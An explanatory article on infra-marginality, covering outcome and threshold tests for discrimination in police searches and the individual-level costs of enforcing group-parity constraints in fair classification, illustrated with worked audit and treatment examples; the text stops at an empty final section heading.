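# Infra-marginality in fair classification: how equalising rates between groups can harm individuals

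## What does infra-marginality mean, and where does the term come from?

Infra-marginality is a statistical problem in comparisons between groups. A decision maker who holds everyone to the same standard will usually still have different success and error rates for different groups, because those rates are averages over many people, most of whom are nowhere near the standard. The term comes from research on discrimination in policing and lending. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning adopted it because many popular definitions of a fair classifier require averages of this kind to match across groups. They now also use it for the harm that results when a classifier, to make the averages match, must change its decisions about some individuals whose own risk has not changed.

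### One threshold, two groups

To sort people into two classes, a classifier usually first estimates each person's risk, which is the probability, given the available information, that the person has or will have some outcome. It then assigns each person to a class by comparing their risk with a threshold.

An invented tax office has to choose which returns to audit. The bad outcome is an understated tax bill. The taxpayers fall into two groups of 1,000 each. Group A is the advantaged group, meaning the one that is socially better placed. In most examples, the advantaged group also has less of the bad outcome. For simplicity, each return has a 10%, 50% or 90% risk of this outcome, and the office audits every return with a risk above 40%.

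| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns at 10% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Returns at 50% risk | 150 | 250 |
| Returns at 90% risk | 50 | 250 |
| Audited and understated (true positives) | 120 | 350 |
| Audited but correct (false positives) | 80 | 150 |
| Not audited but understated (false negatives) | 80 | 50 |
| Not audited and correct (true negatives) | 720 | 450 |

The top three rows show each group's risk distribution, or how its members are spread across the levels of risk. The mean of that distribution is the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome: 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The other four rows are the cells of a confusion matrix. The office uses a single threshold, since it audits everyone whose risk is above 40%, whatever their group. Cut-offs of 40% for A and 60% for B would be group-specific thresholds. The margin is the level of risk at which the decision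 changes, and people at the margin are those whose risk is right at the threshold.

A group-parity constraint requires some rate computed from the decisions to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal shares of each group to receive the decision, and the office violates it by auditing 20% of A and 50% of B. False positive rate parity requires equal shares of the people without the outcome to be flagged. Among honest taxpayers, the office audits 10% in A (80 of 800) and 25% in B (150 of 600). Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning equal shares of the people with the outcome are flagged. The office catches 60% of them in A and 87.5% in B. Equalized odds requires both the false positive rates and the true positive rates to match. The office does satisfy calibration, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their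 group. In both A and B, half of the returns scored at 50% are understated.

These gaps come from the groups' different risk distributions, not from a double standard. The false positive rate is the sum of (1 − risk) over the people flagged, divided by the sum of (1 − risk) over the whole group. In group A, 75 honest taxpayers from the 50% level and 5 from the 90% level are flagged, which is 80 out of 800, or 10%. In group B, the figures are 125 and 25, which is 150 out of 600, or 25%. The threshold only determines who is flagged. A rate like this is an infra-marginal statistic, meaning an average over people away from the margin, so it depends on the risk distribution as well as on the threshold.

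The example assumes that the office's risk figures are right. If auditors had examined group B's returns more closely in the past, the records would exaggerate the difference between the groups. An error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups is called label bias.

### The outcome test

An analyst who suspects that police officers search black drivers too readily can use two simple tests. The benchmark test compares how often officers search each group. But officers see things the records leave out, and if one of those things is more common in one group, search rates will differ for a legitimate reason. The economist Gary Becker proposed a way around this problem, the outcome test, in 1957 and returned to it in his Nobel lecture. It compares the results of decisions instead of their frequency. If bankers apply one standard, the black borrowers they accept should repay about as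 often as the white borrowers they accept. A higher repayment rate among the black borrowers suggests that bankers lend only to exceptionally reliable black applicants. For searches, the test works in the opposite direction, because a search is a burden and a loan is a benefit. A lower hit rate (the share of searches that turn up contraband) for one group suggests that officers search that group on weaker evidence. The outcome test appeals largely because the analyst doesn't need to know what the decision maker saw.

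In the tax office example, the threshold for an audit is a 40% risk in both groups, but audits find an understatement 60% of the time in group A and 70% of the time in group B. Audits of group B succeed more often because half of its audited taxpayers have a 90% risk, compared with a quarter of group A's. By Becker's reasoning, the lower rate in group A would wrongly imply that the office audits that group on weaker evidence.

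A marginal case is one that could go either way, and an infra-marginal case lies clear of the decision threshold. Discrimination in Becker's sense concerns where police set the threshold for searching a driver. The hit rate measures the average success of all searches, so a lower hit rate for minority drivers does not prove that police set a lower threshold for them. Ayres (2002), in *Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices*, gave the first detailed account of this flaw under the name "infra-marginality". Economists had seen the point before, and Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, cite a version from 1981.

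Ayres listed other weaknesses of the outcome test. An observable trait may predict contraband in one racial group but not in another, and an officer who relies on it for everyone, to treat the races alike, can produce unequal hit rates. The test can also miss officers who use race as a statistical clue to raise their success rate. Ayres still thought outcome tests could be credible evidence of racial profiling, especially alongside other kinds of evidence.

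The standard illustration comes from *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016). Suppose white drivers come in two easily distinguished types, with a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers in two types with a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Their searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and their searches of black drivers 50% of the time. An analyst who relied on these hit rates would accuse the officers of discriminating against black drivers, although race plays no part in the rule. Hit rates also reveal little about the threshold. If the officers openly applied a double standard, with a threshold of 5% for black drivers and 45% for white drivers, they would search the same people and have the same hit rates.

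Two types per group may look contrived, so Simoiu and colleagues also drew two scenarios with smooth, ordinary-looking risk distributions for red and blue drivers. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Because officers search red drivers more often and find contraband less often, the benchmark test and the outcome test both indicate discrimination against red drivers. That is correct in one scenario, where the search threshold is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue. In the other, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue, so the discrimination is against blue drivers.

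The scenarios differ in the spread of risk among blue drivers. In the misleading scenario the spread is wide, with many blue drivers who are plainly innocent, which lowers their search rate, and many others who are plainly suspicious, which raises their hit rate. Simoiu and colleagues suggest ordinary reasons the spread could differ between groups. Innocent members of a group that expects discrimination may act as nervously as the guilty, or one group may have more practice at concealment. Either would make risk harder to judge in that group, so its members' estimated risks would be closer together.

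### Could the average driver be the marginal one?

One defence of the outcome test predates Ayres's article. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, based it on a model in which drivers and police react to each other. The model, set out in a 1999 working paper, assumes that officers want to find drugs but bear a cost for each search, and that drivers know how likely a search is when they choose whether to carry drugs. If drivers of some description carried drugs with a probability above the officers' break-even point, officers would search all of them, and carrying would no longer be worthwhile. If the probability fell below that point, officers would search none of them, and carrying would become attractive. The carrying rate is therefore stable only at the break-even point, for every description of driver that the police can tell apart.

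If that is right, infra-marginality disappears, because every driver has the same risk and the average hit rate equals the threshold. Search rates can still differ by race. If a driver gains *u* by carrying undetected and loses *j* when caught, officers must search with probability *u*/(*u* + *j*) to keep that driver indifferent between carrying and not carrying, and this probability may be higher for one race than for another. Economists call it statistical discrimination when officers search one race more because that is efficient. Officers are prejudiced if they accept a lower chance of success with one race, and in this model only prejudice produces unequal hit rates.

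The data covered some 1,590 searches by the Maryland State Police on I-95 between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers made up 63% of the people searched. Knowles and colleagues reported hit rates of 34% for black drivers, 32% for white drivers and 11% for Hispanic drivers. The black and white rates are statistically indistinguishable, which is consistent with no prejudice against black drivers, but the lower Hispanic rate suggests prejudice against Hispanic drivers. Knowles and colleagues added in the published article that the same analysis would suggest bias against white drivers if the police value only large drug finds.

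Simoiu and colleagues cite a criticism by the criminologists Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer that the model assumes drivers and officers are rational actors and every driver knows the exact chance of a search. Persico and Todd (2008), in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, defended the model with further Maryland evidence. But the main finding depended on the stretch of road studied. I-95 accounted for only about a third of the searches that the state police recorded. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, used all the recorded searches from the same years and found hit rates of 35% for white drivers, 29% for black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. Under the model, these rates are evidence of discrimination against black drivers as well as Hispanic drivers. Some of the gap may reflect searches being easier in heavily policed places.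 In a longer run of data, to 2006, allowing for location removed about a fifth of the gap.

Small changes to the assumptions can also change the conclusion. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, Dharmapala allowed for two levels of offence and for police often never seeing a potential offender. Under these assumptions, the I-95 data are equally consistent with prejudice against black men and with no prejudice. Strategic behaviour does not always make the outcome test valid, either. In *Outcome Tests for Policies*, Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) show that when a decision maker commits to a rule in advance, knowing that people will adapt to it, the best rule gives different marginal outcomes across groups even without a discriminatory motive.

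### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues took another course. They kept the risk distributions and tried to estimate them together with the thresholds. Their threshold test rests on a simple story about each traffic stop:

1. The officer sizes up the driver and arrives at a probability that the driver has contraband. The model treats this number as a random draw from a curve specific to the driver's race and the officer's department.
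2. The officer searches if the probability reaches a threshold, which may also differ by race and department.
3. If there is a search, it turns up contraband with the probability that the officer had in mind.

Fitting the model to data raises the problem of the red and blue drivers, because there are more unknowns than observed numbers. Four racial groups in 100 police departments make 400 combinations. Each has three unknowns (the mean of its risk curve, how tightly the curve bunches, and the threshold) but only two observed numbers, a search rate and a hit rate, so there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed numbers. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the unknowns by assuming that the mean and the tightness of every curve can each be built from one term for race and one for department. The 400 curves then take only 206 numbers to describe, which together with the 400 thresholds makes 606 unknowns.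 They use a Bayesian procedure to search for the values that best reproduce the observed rates, pooling evidence across departments. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017), which applied the method to national data, calls it a hybrid of the outcome and benchmark approaches.

The first application covered 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

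| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

Officers appear to search black and Hispanic drivers on less than half the suspicion they require for white drivers. Hit rates alone would have shown a three-point difference between black and white drivers. They would also have suggested discrimination against Asian drivers, whose estimated threshold is close to that for white drivers. The two older tests both indicated discrimination against black drivers in 57 departments and gave conflicting results in 42. The estimated thresholds were lower for black and Hispanic drivers in nearly all of these departments.

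Raleigh is the case where infra-marginality seems to have seriously distorted the outcome test. Officers there searched 4% of the black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The hit rates alone suggest discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test suggests the opposite, estimating that officers searched black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, but white drivers only when it was at least 9%. It reconciles the lower threshold for black drivers with their higher hit rate by inferring that their risk distribution has a heavier upper tail, with four times as large a share above 20% risk as among white drivers. Some independent evidence supports that tail. Stops of black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and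 searches on that ground succeed 52% of the time. That figure also counts against the model of Knowles and colleagues, in which nothing an officer can see should predict success. Even so, Simoiu and colleagues grant that it is hard to know which test better describes Raleigh.

They checked the statewide result in several ways. When they counted only searches based on probable cause and left out those that seemed to depend on a driver's probation status, the thresholds rose but stayed in the same order: 8% for black drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers, 38% for Asian drivers and 40% for white drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the apparent "discrimination" almost disappeared, as it should. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious contraband in some groups, which might justify a lower threshold, because the records do not give the suspected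 offence. Differences in search policy between neighbourhoods within one department could also distort the test's results.

### Later versions and a co-author's doubts

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the original risk curves with a family that is easier to compute, which cut the time for one analysis from nearly two hours to under a minute. They applied the test to 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City and again estimated lower thresholds for frisking black and Hispanic people. They also extended it to the decision to stop someone, using census figures because there is no record of the people officers don't stop. Halving or doubling the assumed white share of passers-by barely changed the estimated thresholds, which stayed near 6% for white pedestrians, 1% for black pedestrians and 2% for Hispanic pedestrians.

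The sharpest criticism of the threshold test came from Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. Sharad Goel had helped to devise the test. They write that its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine the estimates. The 606 unknowns can be estimated only by assuming a shape for the curves. Gaebler and Goel propose a much simpler test, in which researchers conclude that a group faces a lower search threshold only when officers both search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches.

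The two older tests can each fail, but Gaebler and Goel prove that they cannot both fail in the same direction if, as risk rises, one group's share of the people at each risk level only rises or only falls. One group then tends to have lower risk, both overall and among people above any given cut-off. Suppose officers search group 1 more often than group 0 and with less success. If group 1's threshold were at least as high as group 0's, officers could not search group 1 more often if it were the lower-risk group, and could not have less success searching it if it were the higher-risk group. Group 1's threshold must therefore be lower.

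The tax office audits group B more often, but those audits also succeed more often, so the two comparisons disagree and the test does not indicate discrimination. The test still gives a misleading result for the blue drivers, because their wide spread makes them relatively common at both ends of the scale, which violates the condition. Gaebler and Goel checked the condition in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and found that it holds approximately.

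Their rule also helps sort the North Carolina results. Statewide, officers searched black and Hispanic drivers more often and with less success than white drivers, so the case for discrimination there does not depend on the threshold test's curves. In Raleigh, the search-rate and hit-rate comparisons disagree, and the conclusion about black drivers depends heavily on the curves' assumed shapes. Applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the combined rule indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest. Judged by hit rates alone, about a third of the agencies would have appeared to search white people on weaker evidence than black people.

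Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found another sign of the looseness that Gaebler and Goel describe. Some researchers run the threshold test separately on stops in daylight and after dark, when officers find it harder to see a pedestrian's race. When the test was fitted this way to New York stops, it produced very different risk distributions for the same group by day and by night, which is hard to believe because the stops took place at the same hour of the evening. Yuan and Ye force the distribution to stay the same and allow the threshold only to fall after dark. In simulations, their version detected more of the biased precincts but estimated the thresholds less accurately. The simulated data satisfied the same constraints that their version imposes.

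All of these methods assume that a decision maker has a threshold on risk, an assumption Canay and colleagues question. A bail judge may weigh a defendant's risk of misconduct against the harm jail would do to that defendant, such as a lost job or a family in trouble. Defendants at this judge's margin then differ in risk, and comparing marginal cases can suggest bias where there is none, or hide it, even if the extra considerations have nothing to do with race. They show that the comparison is valid only if the judge acts as though following a cut-off that doesn't vary with anything unobserved, except possibly the group in question.

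### Three uses of the word

Infra-marginality originally referred to a flaw in a statistical test. An outsider who does not know the decision maker's threshold tries to infer it from an average, and may judge the decision maker wrongly as a result. The term is still used in this sense. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review that applies Gaebler and Goel's rule, notes that "averages over accepted papers are not averages over marginal papers".

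Some recent papers stretch the word to cover any difference between groups' distributions. Tong, Jung and colleagues define it this way in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), for which they asked 85 people to rate the fairness of hypothetical cancer-prediction models. They represented the difference between two racial groups by the accuracy of a model trained on each group alone, for instance 88% and 78%. The study is informative about attitudes to unequal accuracy, but its definition leaves out the margin. Two groups can have different distributions even when nobody draws a false inference from an average or changes a decision to equalise averages.

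The remaining use of the term, in fair classification, is for a harm that a constrained classifier does to people. Here the designer sets the threshold, so it does not have to be inferred. The harm arises when the designer must also make an infra-marginal statistic match across groups. To equalise its false positive rates of 10% and 25%, the tax office must move the cut-off for at least one group and so treat equal risks unequally, unless it audits everyone or no one. A taxpayer in group A at 50% risk could then be audited while one in group B at the same risk is not. The degree of infra-marginality is the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a single threshold on true risk would give them.

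## How does forcing equal rates change decisions for people whose risk is unchanged?

Moving a group's cut-off does harm only if the old cut-off was in the right place. A short calculation weighing benefits against harms supports the claim that it was, and that the same cut-off is right for everyone. The calculation also measures the loss from each decision that a group-parity constraint changes.

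### Where the threshold comes from

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, set out the calculation for any choice between acting and not acting on a person, such as treating or not treating a patient. Acting on someone who has the outcome brings a benefit *h* (a hit), and leaving alone someone who doesn't have it brings a benefit *q*. Acting on someone without the outcome has a cost *f* (a false alarm), and leaving alone someone with it has a cost *m* (a miss). If the person's risk is *r*, the average result of each choice is:

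- acting: *r* × *h* − (1 − *r*) × *f*
- not acting: (1 − *r*) × *q* − *r* × *m*

The net value of acting is the difference between the two lines, which simplifies to *K* × (*r* − *t*), where *K* = *h* + *q* + *f* + *m* and *t* = (*q* + *f*)/*K*. Acting is worthwhile when *r* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the threshold. It depends only on the stakes in the four cases. If those stakes are the same for everyone, the threshold should not depend on a person's group, although the group may help in estimating the person's risk.

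The formula is often simpler. A treatment, for example, burdens every patient who receives it (through side effects, time and money) but benefits only those who have the disease, so the threshold is the burden divided by the benefit. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to pretrial detention. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the burden of detaining someone, the threshold is a 50% risk.

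The formula also gives the average loss from a wrong decision, which is proportional to the distance between the person's risk and the threshold. A patient just above the threshold loses almost nothing, on average, by going without treatment, while a patient far above it loses a lot. The total value of a set of decisions is the sum of the individual values, so the rule that is best for each person is also best overall. This assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, that there is enough treatment for everyone the rule selects, and that average results are what matter.

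### A worked example

Suppose a treatment's benefit to a patient with the disease is five times its cost, so treatment is worthwhile above a 20% risk. The doctors know every patient's risk. Group A is again the advantaged group, and each group has 1,000 members. The last column of the table gives the net value of treating one person, *r* − 0.20, where one unit is the benefit of treating one person who has the disease, before subtracting the cost.

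| Risk of disease | Group A | Group B | Net value of treating one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 300 | −0.15 |
| 15% | 300 | 300 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 150 | 200 | +0.05 |
| 50% | 50 | 200 | +0.30 |

With a single threshold, the doctors treat the patients in the bottom two rows. This is worth 22.5 units in group A and 70 in group B, the most that any decisions based on the same information could achieve, but the rates differ widely between the groups.

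| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.25% | 21% |
| Share treated | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 15.9% | 31.6% |
| True positive rate | 47.2% | 71.4% |

Every patient already has the decision that is best for them, so changing any decision makes that patient worse off on average. The least harmful changes are to the patients closest to the threshold. Treating a patient at 15% risk, or leaving one at 25% untreated, loses 0.05 units.

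To achieve demographic parity, the doctors have to close a gap of 200 patients. They could treat 200 more members of A, all at 15% risk, stop treating the 200 members of B at 25% risk, or do some of each. Every option loses 10 units, so the calculation does not favour any of them, but they affect patients very differently. Only adding patients from A gives 200 people a treatment that is not worthwhile at their level of risk, while only removing patients from B takes a worthwhile treatment away from 200 people, 50 of whom have the disease.

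False positive rate parity breaks the tie between treating more people in A and treating fewer in B. Each extra patient treated in A at 15% risk adds an average of 0.85 false positives to a group with 867.5 healthy members, which raises A's rate by 0.098 percentage points. Withholding treatment from a patient in B at 25% risk lowers B's rate by slightly less, 0.095 points. Needlessly treating about 161 members of A, about 137 of them healthy, therefore closes the gap with the smallest loss, 8.1 units. Decisions for group B don't change.

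Equal opportunity favours the opposite adjustment, because it counts only patients with the disease. Withdrawing treatment from a member of B at 25% risk lowers B's true positive rate by 0.119 percentage points, while treating a member of A at 15% risk raises A's by 0.113. Equalising the rates with the smallest total loss, 10.2 units, means ending treatment for all 200 members of B at 25% risk and starting it for about 4 members of A. B's true positive rate falls from 71.4% to 47.6%, and A's rises by less than half a percentage point.

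So the choice of constraint determines which group is harmed, and in this example the disadvantaged group loses treatment under a constraint called equal opportunity. The doctors could instead raise A's true positive rate to B's level by treating 214 more members of A. The loss would then be 10.7 units, only about half a unit more. Equal opportunity is satisfied when the two rates match at any level, so a designer who looks only for the smallest loss may lower one group's rate to avoid a very small additional loss.

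Individual outcomes also vary widely around the average loss of 0.05 units per person. Of the 200 members of B who lose treatment, the 50 with the disease are each worse off by 0.8 units, and the 150 without it are each better off by 0.2. Nobody can tell beforehand who has the disease, so each person faces a worse gamble than under the single threshold, even though their risk has not changed.

### Why the cheapest rule has a threshold for each group

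The changes in the example all begin with the patients nearest the threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They assume that risk varies smoothly across the whole scale, with no large number of people at exactly the same risk. Under this assumption, the most valuable rule that satisfies demographic parity acts on everyone whose risk is above a threshold for their group. The same is true of false positive rate parity, with different thresholds.

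The proof is easy for demographic parity, which requires the doctors to treat the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, they do best by treating each group's riskiest members.

For false positive rate parity, the proof shows that any rule not equivalent to a risk threshold in each group can be improved by changing who is treated, so it cannot be the best one. Suppose that under such a rule, doctors treat 100 people at 15% risk, 85 of whom are healthy, and leave many people at 25% risk in the same group untreated. If they stop treating those 100, they can instead treat 113 people at 25% risk, of whom 85 are also healthy. The group's false positive rate stays the same, but the treatment reaches 28 people with the disease instead of 15. Because this swap doesn't change the false positive rates, the result also holds when the constraint allows the groups' rates to differ by some fixed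 amount.

Equalising rates is slightly more complicated when many people have the same risk. In the example, equal false positive rates require treating 161 of the 300 members of A at 15% risk, so the doctors would have to choose among people with identical risks, presumably by lot. If risks varied smoothly, they could lower A's threshold a little instead.

Later work extends the theorem. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) cites a result of this kind for a broad family of constraints. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give explicit formulas for the case where both kinds of error are equally costly and the unconstrained threshold is 50%. The formulas use a single number, λ, which works as a price on the gap between the groups:

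- Under demographic parity, the thresholds are ½ + λ/(2π) for one group and ½ − λ/(2π) for the other, where π is each group's share of the population.
- Under equal opportunity, they are 1/(2 − λ/π₁) and 1/(2 + λ/π₁), where π₁ is the share of the population who belong to the group and have the outcome.

When λ is zero, both groups have a threshold of 50%. As λ moves away from zero, the thresholds separate and the gap in rates shrinks. Demographic parity is based on everyone treated, so it adds the same penalty to each treatment in one group and the same bonus to each in the other, which shifts each threshold by a fixed amount. Equal opportunity is based only on people who have the outcome, so the penalty or bonus grows with a person's risk, which multiplies each threshold by a factor instead.

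The demographic parity formula shifts the threshold more for minorities, because each changed decision has a larger effect on a small group's rate. The shift is inversely proportional to group size, so if one group is four times as large as the other, the smaller group's threshold moves four times as far. Suppose that group A had 4,000 members with the same mix of risks. Raising its share treated from 20% to 40% would then mean 800 needless treatments, a loss of 40 units, while lowering B's share to 20% would still lose only 10. The two options would no longer be tied, and minimising the loss would mean withdrawing treatment from all 200 members of B at 25% risk.

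### How often does a single threshold give equal rates?

A constraint changes no decisions if a single threshold already satisfies it. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues show in the expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that this would be a remarkable coincidence. Under their Theorem 9, if risks vary smoothly within groups and the best threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of risk distributions, no rule that maximises value satisfies demographic parity or false positive rate parity.

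The proof changes only the number of people whose risk is far from any decision threshold. In the example, the doctors treat 200 of 1,000 people in A and 400 of 1,000 in B. Suppose *x* low-risk people leave group A and *x* low-risk people join group B. The doctors still treat 200 and 400 people, but the shares treated become 200/(1,000 − *x*) and 400/(1,000 + *x*), which are equal only when *x* is 333 and a third. The proof makes the same kind of change to smooth distributions and shows that along any such line of altered populations, at most one point has equal rates. The populations with equal rates therefore take up no volume among all possible populations, just as a flat sheet takes up no volume in a room. A similar calculation for false positive rates counts only people without the outcome.

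"Almost every" in the theorem refers to exact equality. A gap of one in a million violates parity just as a gap of 20 points does, so the theorem alone does not show that the gaps are large or that closing them would do much harm.

The assumption of smooth risks matters too. Acting and not acting are equally good for someone exactly at the threshold, so if many people are there, a decision maker can even out the rates by choosing how many of them to act on, without making any decision worse. If the 200 members of B at 25% risk had been at 20% instead, the doctors could have achieved demographic parity this way. In an appendix, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues construct a similar case for a related theorem about decisions with limited places. In that case, the best rule can satisfy a parity constraint across a range of similar populations. Perfect prediction is another exception. If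 a test revealed exactly who was ill, everyone's risk would be 0 or 1, and both groups would have a false positive rate of zero.

What would the coincidence look like for ordinary, imperfect predictions? Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, worked it out for a classifier that relies on one measurement, with a bell-shaped distribution among people who have the outcome and another among those who don't. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity at every possible balance of costs only if three things match across groups:

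1. the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, relative to their spread
2. the ratio of the two spreads
3. the base rate

The outcome must be equally common in both groups, and the measurement equally informative. The best rule then also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. At one particular weighting of the two types of error, the groups may not need to match as fully. Equal base rates alone don't guarantee that the best rule will meet these criteria. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical populations that have the same average risk. One has a heavier upper tail, and a single threshold gives that group a higher detention rate and a higher false positive rate.

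*Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (Camp, 2025) also gives the direction of the gaps and a minimum size for them. It uses the condition from Gaebler and Goel's test of discrimination, which the example meets because group B's share of the people at each risk level only rises with risk, from 37.5% at 5% risk to 80% at 50%. If the scores are also calibrated, and higher scores go with higher outcome rates, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate at every threshold that selects some people but not everyone.

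When the decision is a treatment, closing any of these gaps with the smallest overall loss therefore means treating people in the lower-risk group who don't need it, withholding treatment from people in the higher-risk group who do, or both. Without the condition, the gaps could reverse direction from one threshold to another.

Camp's minimum sizes are ratios. At any threshold, at least one of two things must be true:

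- The false negative rates, or shares of people with the outcome whom the classifier misses, differ between groups by at least the ratio of the base rates.
- The false positive rates differ by at least the ratio of the shares without the outcome.

In the example, those minimum ratios are 1.58 and 1.10, and the actual ratios are 1.85 and 2.0. A similar pair of bounds applies to the shares selected and not selected. Camp notes that, according to some popular fairness toolkits, such ratios must lie between 80% and 125%. If the base rates are 30% and 50%, Camp's bounds imply that a calibrated classifier with a single threshold must fail that check on at least one error rate, wherever the threshold is.

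### Equalized odds and decisions by lot

Demographic parity and equal opportunity each equalise one rate between groups, which a designer can do by moving thresholds. Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Lowering a group's threshold raises both rates together, and the possible pairs of rates form a curve. The curves for groups with different risk distributions may cross at only a few points, and the thresholds at those points may be poor choices.

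Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a way to equalise true and false positive rates between groups whose ROC curves differ. If the classifier makes some decisions at random, a group can reach any pair of rates below its curve. The designer can therefore worsen the decisions for the group with the better curve until its rates match the other group's.

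In the example, the solution with the smallest total loss leaves group A as it is, with a false positive rate of 15.9% and a true positive rate of 47.2%. Raising B's threshold until its false positive rate is also 15.9% would leave its true positive rate at 51.6%, more than four points above A's. To bring that rate down to A's as well, the doctors would treat about 172 of the 200 members of B at 50% risk and 52 of the 200 at 25% risk, chosen by lot. So about 28 people at 50% risk would go untreated while 52 people at 25% risk were treated. The total loss is 15.8 units, all of it in group B.

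The method can work with even less information. Hardt and colleagues show how to adjust an existing classifier when the designer has only its yes-or-no decisions and each person's group. The new rule then consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision, and a standard optimisation method, linear programming, finds the best four. In the example, these are:

| Original decision | Chance of treatment in group A | Chance of treatment in group B |
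|---|---|---|
| Treat | 100% | 72% |
| Do not treat | 8% | 0% |

The lottery does not depend on risk within these categories, so a member of B at 50% risk is as likely to lose treatment as one at 25%, and a member of A at 5% risk is as likely to gain it as one at 15%. The loss rises to 27 units, more than a quarter of the 92.5 units gained under the single threshold.

Randomised adjustment is nonetheless common. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for equalising error rates, often used as a first step before other adjustments. One attraction is that it doesn't require retraining the classifier.

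Hardt and colleagues also argue for accepting the loss, because equalized odds moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. Equalized odds also has a real advantage over demographic parity, since a perfect classifier always satisfies it but violates demographic parity when base rates differ. The argument about incentives is more convincing for a lender, who loses profit when the classifier gets worse, than for the doctors in the example, whose patients bear the loss. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a group's false positive rate can fall when predictions for that group become less accurate, so a decision maker may have an easier way to comply than collecting better data.

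### Small shifts cost little

When each group has its own threshold, the people whose decisions flip are those whose risk was closest to the original threshold, and they lose the least from a different decision. This weakens the objection that equalising rates harms individuals. Suppose a group's threshold moves by a small amount *d*, and that near the threshold there are *n* people per unit of risk. About *n* × *d* people then get a different decision. Their losses range from zero, for someone at the original threshold, to *d*, for someone at the new one, and average *d*/2. The total loss is therefore about ½ × *n* × *d*².

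The loss rises quickly because it depends on the square of the shift. The table below shows this for a group of 1,000 with 20 people at each percentage point of risk around the threshold.

| Shift in threshold | People affected | Average loss per person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 units |
| 5 points | 100 | 0.025 | 2.5 units |
| 10 points | 200 | 0.05 | 10 units |

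A threshold shift that is ten times as large affects ten times as many people and causes a hundred times as much loss. If two groups have similar risk distributions, equalising their rates may therefore cause so little loss that it is hardly worth arguing about.

Closing the first part of a gap therefore does the least harm. If two groups like the one in the table have a 20-point gap between the shares treated, closing it requires moving each group's threshold by 5 points, for a total loss of 5 units. Closing half the gap loses 1.25 units, a quarter as much. This is a good argument for constraints that tolerate some difference. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) proves that, for one class of problems, the thresholds move further and the best classifier makes more errors as the permitted gap shrinks.

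For a given shift in the threshold, the loss is larger when more people are near it. But when the constraint fixes the gap to be closed, having more people near the threshold means it doesn't have to move as far. With only 10 people at each percentage point instead of 20, closing the same 20-point gap would take a shift of 10 points in each group, and the loss would be 10 units instead of 5. The first worked example is an extreme case because it has no patients between 15% and 25% risk. The first decision to change therefore causes as much loss as the next, and none causes only a small loss.

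The size of real shifts depends on the data, and they are not always small. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that exact parity would move a 25% threshold by six to nine percentage points for defendants in Broward County, Florida.

The approximation also fails when decisions are made by lot, because a lot can change decisions for people far from the threshold. In the solution for equalized odds that uses the patients' risks, the 28 members of B at 50% risk account for more than half of the 15.8 units lost. The number of changed decisions does not measure this loss. Demographic parity changes 200 of the 2,000 decisions in the example and loses 10 units. Equalized odds based only on the yes-or-no decisions changes about 178 and loses 27 units, so it has a lower degree of infra-marginality but does far more harm.

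## What happens to patients when screening or treatment rates are equalised?

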